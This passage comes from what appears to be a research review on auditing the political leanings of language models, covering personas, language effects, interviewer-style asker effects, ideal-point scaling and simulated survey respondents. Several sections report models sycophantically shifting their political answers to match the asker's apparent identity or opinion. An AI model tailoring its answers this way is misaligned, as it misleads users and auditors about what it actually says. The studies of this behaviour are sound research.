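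This fits the previous section's finding that temperature had no detectable effect on PCT scores, because a setting can change what the variation consists of without changing the average. It also means that repeating one prompt at temperature zero provides almost no information about reliability. The effect was much stronger in the Qwen models than in the Gemma models, whose answers were already close to all-or-nothing.

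Debevc and colleagues use a temperature of 1 for their main results. They justify this partly by saying that it maximises what they call the ideological signal, but their own curves show the signal falling steadily as the temperature rises, so it would be larger at zero. A better reason for choosing 1 is that it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

### What the "signal" measures

Debevc and colleagues define "signal" as the standard deviation of a model's average scores across the six conditions. It measures how far apart the personas are, and therefore how steerable the model is. It doesn't measure the model's default position.

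A model that scored -5 on the economic axis whatever persona it received would have a very firm political position by the strictest definition, but its signal would be zero. Another model might score 0 by default and with the centrist persona, -7 with both left-wing personas and +7 with both right-wing ones. Its signal would be about 5.7 because it adopted the personas well, even though it had no lean of its own.

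To estimate the model's default position, we need the average score without a persona and the spread of the 300 prompts around it. If the standard deviation across prompts were 1 point, the standard error of the average would be about 0.06. This design can therefore estimate the average very precisely even when individual prompts give different results, provided that we accept the range of prompts as the right one.

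The effect of personas grew with model size, most clearly in the Gemma family. The 12B Gemma model moved from its default economic score of -2.73 to +6.94 with a laissez-faire persona and -7.42 with a Marxist one. This range of more than 14 points is far larger than any effect of language or wording. Detailed persona descriptions pushed the larger models further towards the economic extremes than short labels did, but made no difference to models below 8B.

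The authoritarian-left persona was the exception. In the seven models above 1B parameters, an average of 74% of economic answers moved left as instructed, but only 48% of social answers moved in the authoritarian direction, about what chance would give. The models can give authoritarian answers. With the authoritarian-right persona, the largest Gemma model did so on 81% of social items and the largest Qwen model on 75%. Refusal doesn't explain the failure either, since a search found refusal phrases in only 0.04% of the written explanations.

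Under some of those explanations, the questionnaire may be at fault. When playing the authoritarian left, the 27B Gemma model rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality, and rejected "an eye for an eye" because crime has social causes. The PCT scores both answers as libertarian, but a committed authoritarian socialist could well give the same answers. Debevc and colleagues list this mismatch as a possible explanation, along with gaps in the training data and the effects of safety training, but their experiment doesn't show which is responsible.

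### Language against model

In Debevc and colleagues' study, scores shifted with the language but kept their general arrangement. A libertarian-left persona generally stayed closer to the libertarian-left corner than to the authoritarian-right one in every language tested. The size of the shift did not depend in any simple way on how widely used a language is, since Slovenian and Persian moved scores about as much as French and German. They conclude that the models apply one political map in every language, with some drift, instead of adopting the politics of each language's speakers.

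Language made a difference in other studies too. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave the PCT to seven open models in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the instructions in each. Both coordinates differed significantly between languages in every model. In the 32B version of Cohere's Aya Expanse, 53 of the 91 pairs of languages differed significantly on the social axis, compared with 28 in the 8B version. Yet the larger model's scores in nearly all languages were closer together than the smaller model's. The significance test compares the gap between languages with the scatter across wordings, so a small gap can be significant if the scatter is even smaller. The higher count therefore doesn't show that language matters more in the larger model. Some models also gave far more unusable answers in certain languages, as Llama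 3.1 8B did in Russian, which could shift a score without any change in political content.

In Alali and colleagues' study of international disputes, translation changed models' stances more often than any other intervention, at least in the seven models with translated prompts. One possible reason is that texts in different languages take different sides in such disputes. For example, Turkish texts may support Turkey's claims in the Aegean more often than Greek texts do.

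*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the variation comes from language and how much from the choice of model, which none of the studies above does. It covers 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics, including immigration, gender and public transport, and uses written passages instead of multiple-choice questions. For each combination of model, language and topic, called a cell, the model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request, for a total of about 74,000 passages.

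To score the passages, they used embedding models, programs that turn a text into a list of numbers representing its content. In each cell they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) to tell the passages for and against apart, then applied it to the neutral ones. A neutral passage scores close to +1 if it resembles the model's own case for the position and close to -1 if it resembles the case against. The average for the cell is its "neutral point". The variance of the scores broke down as follows:

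| Source of variation | Share of total variance |
|---|---|
| Within a cell | 88.02% |
| Language × topic | 6.42% |
| Topic | 3.13% |
| Model × language × topic | 1.07% |
| Language | 1.01% |
| Model × language | 0.26% |
| Model × topic | 0.06% |
| Model | 0.04% |

Amayuelas and colleagues call everything below the first row systematic variance, about 12% of the total. Language and its interaction with topic make up 62% of this variance, while model and all its interactions make up 12%. Their headline result is therefore that language explains about five times as much as the choice of model. Most of the language effect depends on the topic, so Arabic, for example, does not generally produce more conservative text. The widest gap between two languages was between Arabic and Japanese on democracy.

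Because 88% of the variation lies within cells, a single passage is a poor basis for judging a model, but not all of that variation is prompt sensitivity in the sense used here. The ten neutral prompts in a cell asked for different genres and different aspects of the topic, rather than rewording one question. Some of the variation is probably measurement noise, since each probe was trained on only 20 passages. Differences between prompts that affected all the models alike account for at most 45.3% of the within-cell variance. Randomness in decoding contributes little, since regenerating five models' neutral passages at temperature zero lowered the within-cell share only from 87.3% to 86.8%.

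### Do the two studies disagree?

Two studies report very different effects of language, but their results may be compatible. Debevc and colleagues report that language shifts a model by less than a point on a scale where personas shift it by 14, while Amayuelas and colleagues find that language accounts for far more of the variation than the model does. Debevc and colleagues analysed each model separately, so they never estimated the model's share. Their personas are instructions to a model, and instructions can have a large effect even when models differ little from one another.

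The two studies also use different scales. The PCT places every model on one fixed scale, whereas Amayuelas and colleagues draw a new scale for each cell, which can hide differences between models. Suppose we could place passages about immigration on a common scale from -10 (against) to +10 (for). One model's case against lies at -6, its case for at +2 and its neutral passages at -2. Another model's case against lies at -2, its case for at +6 and its neutral passages at +2. On the common scale, the two models' neutral passages are four points apart. On each model's own scale, the neutral passages lie halfway between the two poles, so the difference disappears.

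Separate scales would hide a difference between languages just as they would hide one between models, so they don't automatically make language look more important than the model. With separate scales, the study measures whether a model's neutral writing sits midway between its own two cases. That could vary little from model to model even if the models would disagree on a questionnaire. One way to find out would be to train one probe per topic on passages from all the models and languages and score the same neutral passages with it, but Amayuelas and colleagues trained no probe across cells.

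Translation is a more direct threat to the language result. All 11 models received the same phrases, translated by a single model, Claude Opus 4.7. If the word for "regarding" sounds slightly approving in one language, it will push every model the same way and show up as an effect of language. The shared translations could also partly explain why the average pattern of ten models predicts that of the eleventh with a correlation of 0.61. To gauge the risk, the researchers compared synonyms within a language. Changing one word of the request to a synonym moved the neutral point by 0.163, about twice as much as changing the model (0.085), while changing the language moved it by 0.284. An effect of language beyond the choice of words therefore seems likely, but its size is uncertain without a second translation.

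In a human check, three raters judged passages in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian without seeing the probe's scores. Their average ratings for each topic correlated with those scores at between 0.51 and 0.77, which is reasonable support for comparing topics within a language. But the headline result depends on comparing the same topic across languages, which these correlations do not test.

Models can share a political lean even when the model's share of the variation is small, because variance measures only differences. If all 11 models leaned equally far to the left, the lean would appear in the average and the model's share would be zero. A separate part of the study found an imbalance common to all 11 models. Another model, acting as judge, compared the help given in 12,318 pairs of requests to argue for and against a position, and rated it unequal in 14.5% of them. The imbalance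 favoured the "for" side in every model and was concentrated on gender, immigration and climate change. Its size depends on the judge, since on a smaller set of pairs one judge found 14.1% unequal and another only 2.8%, but the judges agreed on its direction and on the topics where it was largest.

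## Do models answer differently depending on who seems to be asking?

Averaging over wordings, languages and option orders does not remove errors that all the prompts share. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answers to the user's apparent views, may cause one such error. Developers train assistants partly on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. If models infer that the person giving a political questionnaire is liberal, sycophancy could produce a left-leaning score under every wording.

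In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel tested this idea on six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They first asked each model 1,643 questions with no information about the asker, consisting of the full PCT, 25 items from Pew's typology quiz and 1,556 questions from Pew's panel. All six models leaned left on all three instruments.

They then repeated the PCT, the typology items and the 500 panel questions that most divide Democrats from Republicans under six conditions. Five conditions added a sentence before the question to introduce the asker, for example "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and the sixth had no introduction. The questions and options stayed the same. They collected one response per model, question and condition, for a total of 30,990 responses across the two phases.

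For the panel questions, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance to measure whether each answer was closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. In a follow-up on the 30 most partisan questions, they asked the models which option the asker wanted to hear. The first column of figures shows the range across the six models, and the second shows the average.

| Stated asker | Answers closer to Democrats | Asker "wants" the Democratic option |
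|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 moved furthest. When the asker was a conservative Republican, only 14–15% of their answers were closer to Democrats. On the PCT, every model except GPT-4o crossed the centre, with DeepSeek-R1 going from -1.26 to +0.73 and Gemini from -1.31 to +0.50.

Adding a sentence to the prompt doesn't have this effect by itself. When the asker was a university researcher auditing AI, the share of answers closer to Democrats stayed within five points of the default for every model, and the shifts had no consistent direction. The pattern also held in all six models when the researchers collected another 36,000 responses, a quarter of them at temperature zero, so chance doesn't explain it either.

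### How lopsided is the effect?

The paper's best-known figure is that models moved eight times as far right for the conservative as left for the progressive, but the difference between the two effects is a better measure than their ratio. The conservative introduction reduced the average distance from Republicans by 0.081, and the progressive one reduced the average distance from Democrats by 0.010. The ratio is unstable because the progressive effect is so small. When the researchers averaged four runs, that effect rounded to zero, which left no meaningful ratio, while the difference hardly changed.

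The distance measure can also miss movement to the left. Suppose half of Democrats choose the most liberal of four options and half choose the next one, while all Republicans choose the most conservative. A model that moves from the second option to the first stays half a step from the Democrats, so the measure shows no shift. If the model instead moves from the second option to the third, its distance from the Republicans falls from two steps to one, and the measure shows a full step. However, a plot that combines the two distances should catch both moves, and it still shows little movement to the left.

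Part of the asymmetry arises because the share of answers closer to Democrats was already high, so it had less room to rise than to fall. At the midpoints of the ranges in the table, the progressive introduction raised that share from 73.5% to 89%, which is 58% of the way to 100%. The conservative introduction lowered it to 28.5%, which is 61% of the way to zero, so the two effects are about the same size relative to the room available.

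### Do models take the default asker for a liberal?

Two explanations of these results are possible. The models may have a left lean of their own and also accommodate the asker. Or they may have no lean, and score left by default only because they assume that a liberal is asking. A simple equation shows what the asymmetry can tell us about this. Let m be the model's own position, a the position it attributes to the asker and w the weight it gives to the asker's views:

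answer = (1 - w)m + wa.

Suppose a progressive asker is at -1, a conservative at +1 and the assumed default asker at d, and w is how strongly the answer depends on the asker's position. Introducing a conservative moves the answer right by w(1 - d), and introducing a progressive moves it left by w(1 + d). Neither shift depends on the model's own position, m. So even without a ceiling, a large shift to the right and a small one to the left would suggest only that the assumed default asker is liberal, and the model itself could still lean left.

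The midpoint between the two scores is more informative, because the askers' positions cancel and leave (1 - w)m. For the six models together, the midpoint is about 59% of answers closer to Democrats, which suggests a modest left lean that doesn't depend on the asker. This is a rough estimate, since the ceiling probably lowers the progressive figure.

The evidence about d is mixed. When the asker gave no introduction, models said 75% of the time that the asker wanted the Democratic option, not far below the 87% for a declared progressive. But when the researchers asked for a description of the default asker, 94% of the 353 replies named a researcher, pollster or similar figure, and the average rating of that person's politics was 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). Törnberg and Schimmel treat the two results as agreeing, but 3.9 is almost exactly the middle of the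 scale, and an asker in the middle would produce nearly equal shifts in both directions.

Another possible explanation for the 75% figure is that a model may report the liberal option as what the asker wants simply because it treats that option as the best answer. The follow-up asked for the expected answer and the model's own answer in the same reply, which makes this projection more likely. The researchers caution that a model's reports about its reasoning may not match the computation that produced its answers.

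A more direct test replaces the supposed academic with somebody else. On the same 30 questions, introducing the asker as "an ordinary American answering a survey" increased the average distance from Democrats by 0.035. A retiree increased it by 0.032, a student doing homework reduced it by 0.008, and the conservative Republican increased it by 0.469. If the default lean were mostly deference to an imagined liberal academic, an ordinary American or a retiree should have removed much of it. GPT-5 came closest to this pattern, moving from 0.172 to 0.315 for the ordinary American, still far below its 0.816 for the conservative. The models may also assume that ordinary Americans hold liberal views, though this seems a less natural assumption.

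Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the default lean is real under audit conditions and that they have not shown it would disappear under a neutral prompt. They doubt that anyone can write such a prompt, because any wording may suggest something about the person asking. Their narrower conclusion, that a single-prompt score partly reflects an assumed asker, is reasonable. The stronger claim that the lean is "in substantial part" accommodation needs better evidence than the asymmetry.

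### A correlation across six models

The paper also relies on the finding that models that leaned further left by default moved further right for the conservative asker (r = +0.80). The researchers call this the signature of accommodation and argue that a model with a firm left-wing ideology should have resisted instead. But how far a model leans from the centre is separate from how firm its answers are, so there is no strong reason to expect the most left-leaning models to be the hardest to move.

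The correlation is uncertain, since with six models the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about -0.03 to 0.98. The correlation is also partly built into the calculation. If L is how far left a model is by default and K is how far left it is with a conservative asker, the shift is L - K, so L is being correlated with a quantity that includes L. Even if L and K were unrelated across models but varied equally, the correlation between L and L - K would be 1/√2, about 0.71.

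In this study the models' scores varied more with the conservative asker than by default, which lowers that benchmark, so arithmetic probably does not explain the whole correlation. Comparing the default scores directly with the scores for the conservative asker avoids the shared term. For the 30 most partisan questions, the paper's figures give a correlation of about -0.55 between the two distances from Democrats. Models closest to Democrats by default tended to be furthest from them with the conservative asker, as the researchers' account would predict, but a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance in six models.

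### Accommodation or instruction-following?

"As a conservative Republican, I want your view" describes the asker, but it opens much like a persona prompt. A model could treat it as a request for a conservative answer, and giving one would then be following an instruction rather than sycophancy. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that models expected a Democratic answer to be welcome even without an introduction, and they point again to the correlation. The first argument concerns the default prompt, so it says little about how models interpret the conservative one. Törnberg and Schimmel concede that some instruction-following is almost certainly involved.

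Macmillan-Scott and colleagues put a short biography before each survey question, giving the user's race, gender, age, education and political ideology. It began "I am" and did not request a view. In the eight models with enough usable answers, the gap between the answers given to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points on a five-point scale (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 1.48 (Qwen 3.6 27B). After allowing for the other factors, stated ideology accounted for between 10% and 37% of the remaining variation, while each of the other four attributes accounted for less than 2%. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the phrase "As a". But a first-person biography followed by a multiple-choice question might still look like a request to fill in the survey for that person.

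Ordinary conversation makes this reading much less likely. Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants for *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*. The user revealed a view over several turns, asked a plain question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two models scored the answers. They counted a reply as a refusal if it laid out both sides without endorsing either.

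On a scale from 0 (abortion illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), GPT-5.5 scored 6.79 when the user had revealed nothing. It averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. It moved 1.6 points toward the liberal users and 2.0 toward the conservative ones, far less than an eightfold difference. This is only one topic, and the users revealed an opinion rather than a party, but it shows that a model that leans liberal by default can still accommodate both sides to a similar degree.

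The other assistants differed widely. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3% of its answers to everyone else, so the asker's politics mainly affected whether it took a position. Google's Gemma 4 refused every time. Grok 4.3 refused about 85% of the time, and its remaining answers averaged 4.05 for strong liberals and 0.07 for strong conservatives. A study that discarded refusals or scored them as centrist would miss most of these differences.

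How much the assistants adapted to the user also depended on the topic. All six, even Gemma 4, moved towards the user's view on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six gave essentially the same answer to every user, while Grok made concessions to climate sceptics. Because the same models adapted to users on some topics but not others, Timoneda argues that their restraint on politics reflects developers' choices.

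### A user's identity and a user's opinion

A model that is told a user's party but not their opinion has to infer what such a person is likely to think. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the effects of identity and stated opinion in 13 models. They wrote 450 short news items, each with evidence for a left-wing and a right-wing position, and asked the models to comment. Some prompts described the user as a member of one of Pew's nine typology groups, some added a first-person argument for one side with no clues about who wrote it, and some did both. Three models scored the replies from -10 (left) to +10 (right).

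The models that responded most to identity tended to respond least to opinion, with a rank correlation of -0.76. Here are four of them, with each figure showing the gap between the shifts for right-wing and left-wing users:

| Model | Identity only | Opinion only |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | -5.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 14.4 | among the lowest |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

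Kimi's negative figure means it moved away from the opinion the user expressed. A test that used only stated opinions would therefore have missed Kimi's strong response to identity.

Combining both kinds of information also shifted answers by well below the sum of the separate shifts. The average combined shift ranged from 3.8 to 7.1 points depending on the model, compared with 6.6 to 10.5 for the sum. When a user described as a committed conservative argued for a left-wing position, Kimi-K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B still moved about seven points to the right, in effect following the group's usual views rather than what this user had just written. The judges agreed less when both kinds of information were present, so the exact sizes of these shifts are uncertain.

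The experiment separates identity from opinion less cleanly than its labels suggest. The description of "Faith and Flag Conservatives", for example, says that members are restrictive on abortion, prefer military strength to diplomacy and strongly support Donald Trump. The prompt therefore supplies much of the group's politics, whereas Fu and colleagues claim that the model has to infer them from a bare label. The experiment is closer to a comparison between a profile of a group's views and an argument from an individual. The negative correlation is still informative, because we can't predict how a model will treat a user who argues a case from how it treats one who has a political profile.

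The judges found that 18% of replies treated one position as the only defensible one when the models knew nothing about the user. This rose to 30% when the models knew the user's identity and 38% when they knew the user's opinion. Models were thus more likely to appear balanced when they changed their stance to suit a user's identity than when they changed it to suit an opinion.

### Identity and drift during an election

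Most of these experiments took place over a short period, but companies update their models. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. These came from combining 573 questions with 22 forms of prompt, including prefixes such as "I am a Democrat" and "I am a Republican". The study used an embedding model to measure the distance between replies.

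All the models analysed reacted to the prefixes to some degree, Gemini 1.0 Pro the most and GPT-4 generally the least. GPT-4o responded more to party than to gender or ethnicity. Its replies without a prefix were slightly closer to those it gave Republicans than to those for Democrats, the opposite of what we would expect if it assumed an unidentified asker was liberal. But this measure records any change in content, whether or not the change has a political direction. For instance, when a self-described Republican asked about healthcare, Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed more Republican priorities without endorsing them.

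The replies also changed over time. Some models' answers fluctuated from day to day even at temperature zero and without internet access, and several models changed abruptly on particular dates. GPT-4o's shift on 2 October coincided with an announced update. Several OpenAI and Anthropic models shifted on 3 September, and Cen and colleagues found no clear cause. The study began using a different version of its Perplexity model that day, so a change in the researchers' own software is one possible cause. The shifts in wording were mostly mild, and measuring how far the wording moved can't show whether a model moved left or right.

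How a model adjusts its answers to different users can also change between versions. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version had stopped accommodating liberals on abortion but still accommodated conservatives. An audit that never varied who seemed to be asking could miss this change.

### The comparison with human surveys

People also adjust their answers to the person asking, which survey researchers call an interviewer effect. Törnberg and Schimmel cite 1988 work by Anderson, Silver and Abramson on how an interviewer's race affected what Black Americans said about racial issues. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend that audits borrow a remedy from survey research by varying the "interviewer" and reporting how much the score changes.

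The effect of who is asking is in one respect easier to measure in models than in people. A person who answered the same questionnaire for a liberal and then for a conservative would remember the first interview and might try to be consistent. A model without memory between sessions can answer each asker as if they were the first, so researchers can measure the effect on a single model instead of comparing groups of respondents.

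In another respect, interviewer effects are harder to study in models than in people. Researchers usually understand an interviewer effect in a person as a distortion of an opinion the person also holds privately, and they can look for that opinion in anonymous questionnaires or compare it with how people vote. A model has no equivalent of a private ballot, since every answer it gives is a response to some prompt. Varying the asker can therefore show how much a score depends on the audience, but there is no special reason to treat any one audience, including the unnamed one in a standard audit, as revealing the model's true position.

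## Do a model's answers hang together as an ideology does?

A model that answers differently for different askers could still have something like an ideology, as long as its answers to each asker fit together. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse called this "constraint". Opinions are constrained to the extent that knowing one of a person's opinions helps us predict the others. In the United States, for example, people who want stricter gun laws are more likely to support abortion rights, although neither view implies the other. Converse argued that most voters' opinions show little constraint. He also thought that much of the constraint that does exist is social, because political elites package opinions together and other people learn which ones go together.

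Researchers normally measure constraint as a correlation across many people, so they can't measure it that way from one model's single set of answers. Instead, they have placed models on scales built from people's answers, had a model answer in the role of many different people, and collected many choices from one model to see whether they contradict one another.

### How the scales work

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between questions and looks for a few hidden variables, called factors, that would explain them. With one factor, and with answers rescaled to have a variance of 1,

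answer = loading × position + everything else.

The loading measures how strongly a question reflects the factor. If "everything else" is unrelated from one question to the next, the correlation between two questions is the product of their loadings. Two questions with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 would have a correlation of 0.56, but if the second loading were 0.1, the correlation would be only 0.08. In a highly constrained public, a single factor would have large loadings on many questions. Principal component analysis (PCA), a closely related method, finds the weighted sum of answers that varies most from person to person.

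Ideal-point models do a similar job for yes/no votes. The usual formula is

P(yes) = F(aθ - b),

where θ is the respondent's ideal point (here, higher means further right) and F(x) = 1/(1 + e^-x), which turns any number into a probability. Each question has two parameters. The first, a, is how sharply the question separates left from right. The second, b, sets where the balance tips, since a respondent at θ = b/a is equally likely to vote yes or no. Psychologists use the same formula to score exams and call it a two-parameter item-response model.

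Suppose a tax cut has a = 2 and b = 1, and a bill to rename a post office has a = 0.2 and b = -2. The chances of a yes vote are then:

| Respondent | Tax cut | Post office |
|---|---|---|
| Left (θ = -1) | 5% | 86% |
| Centre (θ = 0) | 27% | 88% |
| Right (θ = 1) | 73% | 90% |

We can learn a lot about θ from a vote on the tax cut and almost nothing from a vote on the post office. Nobody knows a, b or θ in advance, so software searches for the values that make the recorded votes most likely.

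With this formula, a respondent's estimated θ depends only on the sum of the a values of the questions they voted yes on. If four right-wing proposals, on taxes, guns, abortion and immigration, all have a = 2, someone who supports only the first two gets the same θ as someone who supports only the last two. Someone who answers by tossing a coin and happens to say yes twice also gets that θ. The method produces an ideal point for any set of answers, so having one is not evidence of constraint.

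A scale fitted mostly to people also assumes that each question works the same way for models. In Congress, a bill's *a* value reflects how the parties lined up, which depends on who sponsored the bill, what deals the sponsors made and how hard party leaders pressed their members. A model's answer to a short description of the bill may reflect none of this, but the model still gets a position on the scale.

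### Models among legislators, justices and voters

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* makes the broadest comparison of this kind. It first appeared in May 2025 and has since grown to cover 43 models. The researchers told each model to pretend to be a member of the House of Representatives and vote on 1,221 bills and resolutions from 2007 onwards. They placed 42 of the models on a map with 1,327 real members of Congress, using a two-dimensional model related to the ideal-point model.

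On the main dimension, which separates the parties, the models spread across nearly the whole gap between Democrats and Republicans. The researchers conclude that the models are moderate on this dimension and liberal on the second, which they link to civil rights. The claim that the models are liberal is hard to check, because the paper describes the upper end of the second dimension as conservative and places most models above the Republicans.

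The models looked more left-wing in the other comparisons. On 1,749 Supreme Court cases, every model scored to the left of the moderate conservatives around Chief Justice John Roberts. The researchers also told the models to answer, as a US voter, 46 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans. The first principal component explained 32% of the variation in these answers, compared with about 2% if the questions had been unrelated. All 41 models in this comparison fell on the Democratic side, and several were further left than the average strong Democrat.

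If each model had a single ideal point, models should come out in roughly the same order on every scale, but some move from near one end to near the other. GLM 5 Turbo is among the most conservative models on the congressional scale and among the most liberal on the voter scale, and the reverse is true of Phi 3.5 MoE. GLM 5 Turbo often declined to take a side, so its scores may rest on few answers.

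Llama 3.2 1B is among the most liberal models on the congressional scale, but its extreme ideal point probably reflects the order of the answer options more than any politics. When the researchers shuffled the options for one Congress's bills, its votes under different orders agreed no better than chance. A simpler measure in the same paper, based on how often a model voted with each party in that Congress, puts it among the most Republican-leaning models.

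The researchers describe their estimates as "role-conditioned", meaning that each applies to a model playing a particular role. That description is fair, but accepting it means giving up the idea that a model has one underlying position of the kind the scales were built to find in people.

### Does the study measure inconsistency?

The study is best known for claiming that a model's moderate average can hide strong views on both sides. To compare models with voters, the researchers coded each survey answer as +1 if conservative and -1 if liberal, and measured inconsistency by the variance of each respondent's answers. The median voter scored about 0.79, strong partisans averaged 0.61 and the models averaged 0.60. By this measure, the models resemble strong partisans, although the paper's introduction likens them to the median voter.

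The variance of such answers depends only on the share p that are conservative, and equals 4p(1 - p). A variance of 0.60 means that about 18% (or 82%) of the answers are conservative, and 0.79 means about 27% (or 73%). So the finding that models are as consistent as strong partisans mostly restates the finding that about four in five of their answers are liberal. The measure doesn't show which opinions go together. A principled moderate who supports background checks for gun buyers but opposes a ban on rifles would also score as highly inconsistent.

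The paper's second measure uses the precision of each respondent's estimated θ and has the same weakness. Among respondents who answer the same questions, precision in this model depends on a respondent's position on the scale, not on which answers put them there. A better check would test whether a respondent's answers are about as probable as the formula predicts for someone at that θ. It would flag a liberal who backs the most radical gun laws but rejects the mildest ones.

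This affects what we can conclude about training. The researchers compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models and suggest that tuning makes a model's ideology more coherent:

| Model | Conservative answers, base | Conservative answers, tuned | Variance, base | Variance, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 37% | 20% | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 17% | 0.77 | 0.57 |
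| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46% | 20% | 1.00 | 0.63 |

We would expect the move to the left alone to produce this fall in variance. Tuning may also have linked these models' opinions more closely, but this comparison doesn't show that it did.

For real bills and court cases, the researchers measured how often a model switched between the two parties' majority positions. The median variance was 0.99 for cases, an almost even split. It was 0.66 for bills, which the paper also calls roughly even, but that figure corresponds to siding with one party about 79% of the time. The researchers argue that models switch because the political direction of a bill or case is rarely obvious from its text. If they are right, models give partisan answers most reliably when they can recognise a question as partisan.

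The scores on separate issues are more useful evidence. Each model was scored on each issue, with 0 for the average strong Democrat and 1 for the average strong Republican. About half the scores were below 0 and only about 3% were above 1. Mistral Large scored -0.34 on abortion and -0.46 on immigration but 0.84 on policing. Each issue had only four to eight questions, so one or two unusual answers could produce a score like the one on policing.

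### Agreement under five other framings

The researchers repeated the voter questions with five other framings and compared the answers with the originals, using the same kappa statistic as in the paraphrase tests. Three framings changed only a verb, for example replacing "pretend" with "imagine". A fourth dropped the role, and the fifth asked the model to answer as a language model. The main results cover the 33 models that took a side on at least half of the 92 questions under every framing.

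| Framing | Average kappa, 33 models | Average kappa, all models with a result |
|---|---|---|
| Three changes of verb | 0.765 | 0.669 |
| No role | 0.717 | 0.615 |
| "As an LLM" | 0.621 | 0.526 |

The researchers call the positions "essentially invariant" to the choice of verb, which is too strong. If "support" and "oppose" were equally common, a kappa of 0.765 would mean that about 11 of the 92 answers changed, and 0.621 would mean about 17. Changes of that size could leave a model's overall lean unchanged, but they could easily alter its score on an issue with five questions.

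The ten excluded models also include some of those most sensitive to prompting, among them all five versions of Gemini. Gemini 2.5 Pro took a side on 87% of questions when a reworded prompt told it to be a voter, and on 2% when the prompt gave it no role. Its position on the voter scale therefore describes how it plays a voter, and there are hardly any positions taken without a role to compare it with.

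### Exaggerated divisions and missing variety

A model can also answer as many different people, which makes it possible to measure correlations that a single set of answers can't show. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) gave three models the demographic profile, party and ideology of real survey respondents. The simulated respondents were more ideologically consistent, in Converse's sense, than the real ones. Their answers on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in the human data, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation.

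The most extreme results came from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which answered all of a respondent's questions in one go. It could therefore match later answers to earlier ones, so its figures may overstate how tightly it would link these opinions if each question were asked separately.

In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (November 2026), Fuentes-Jofre and Candia ran a similar test on choices between pairs of policy proposals. They took 20 choices from each of 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults. They then had models from the Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families simulate these people's choices between the same pairs, usually giving the models only the person's age, sex and place on a numbered left-right scale. The researchers fitted one two-dimensional map to the human choices and another to the simulated ones,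 and aligned the two maps using the proposals.

The simulated people's positions varied much less than those of real people. Their variance was between 0.4% and 10.5% of the human variance in the main comparisons, and it was below the human variance in all 270 repeat fits. The models also predicted individuals poorly. On a held-out set of Chilean choices, they matched the real person 53% to 61% of the time, while always picking the more popular proposal would have been right 68% of the time.

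Some of this compression is unavoidable. The model receives the same profile for two people of the same age, sex and politics, so it can't reproduce their other differences. The researchers acknowledge this limit. The comparison is good evidence that these simulations vary less than people do, but weaker evidence that the models couldn't represent human variety if they had fuller profiles.

The prompt had a large effect on the political pattern. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed between 12.3% and 31.2% of choices. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia then added a few words to the prompt for one model, Qwen3-32B, labelling the ends of the scale as extreme left and extreme right. This changed 28.1% of its Chilean choices. They also compared which proposals divided left from right among simulated and real people. In Chile, with the proposals in their original order, the correlation was -0.44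 without the labels, meaning the model had the divide partly backwards. Adding the labels raised it to +0.41.

Unlike the swap, the labels gave the model information it may have needed. A person who had misread the scale would also give different answers once it was explained, so this result is weak evidence that the model's political knowledge is unstable. With the clearer scale and the same order of proposals, the variance in the simulated Chileans' answers fell even further below the human figure, from 6.2% to 1.6% of it.

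A simulated public can show both the exaggerated differences that one study finds and the compression that the other finds, if members of each camp are too much alike and the camps are too far apart. Even with the labels, the simulated left-right divide over proposals in Chile was about 2.7 times as large as the real one.

### Do a model's choices fit a single utility function?

Neither study of simulated publics tests what a model prefers when it isn't playing anyone. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did so by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, from a set of 500 that ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining property rights. They presented each pair in both orders and then fitted a utility, or numerical value, to each outcome. In their model the utility of an outcome x varies randomly around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), so that

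P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) - μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If three outcomes have average utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and every variance is 0.5, a model should choose the second over the first 84% of the time, the third over the second 84% of the time, and the third over the first 98% of the time. Choices are coherent in this sense if one set of utilities predicts them all.

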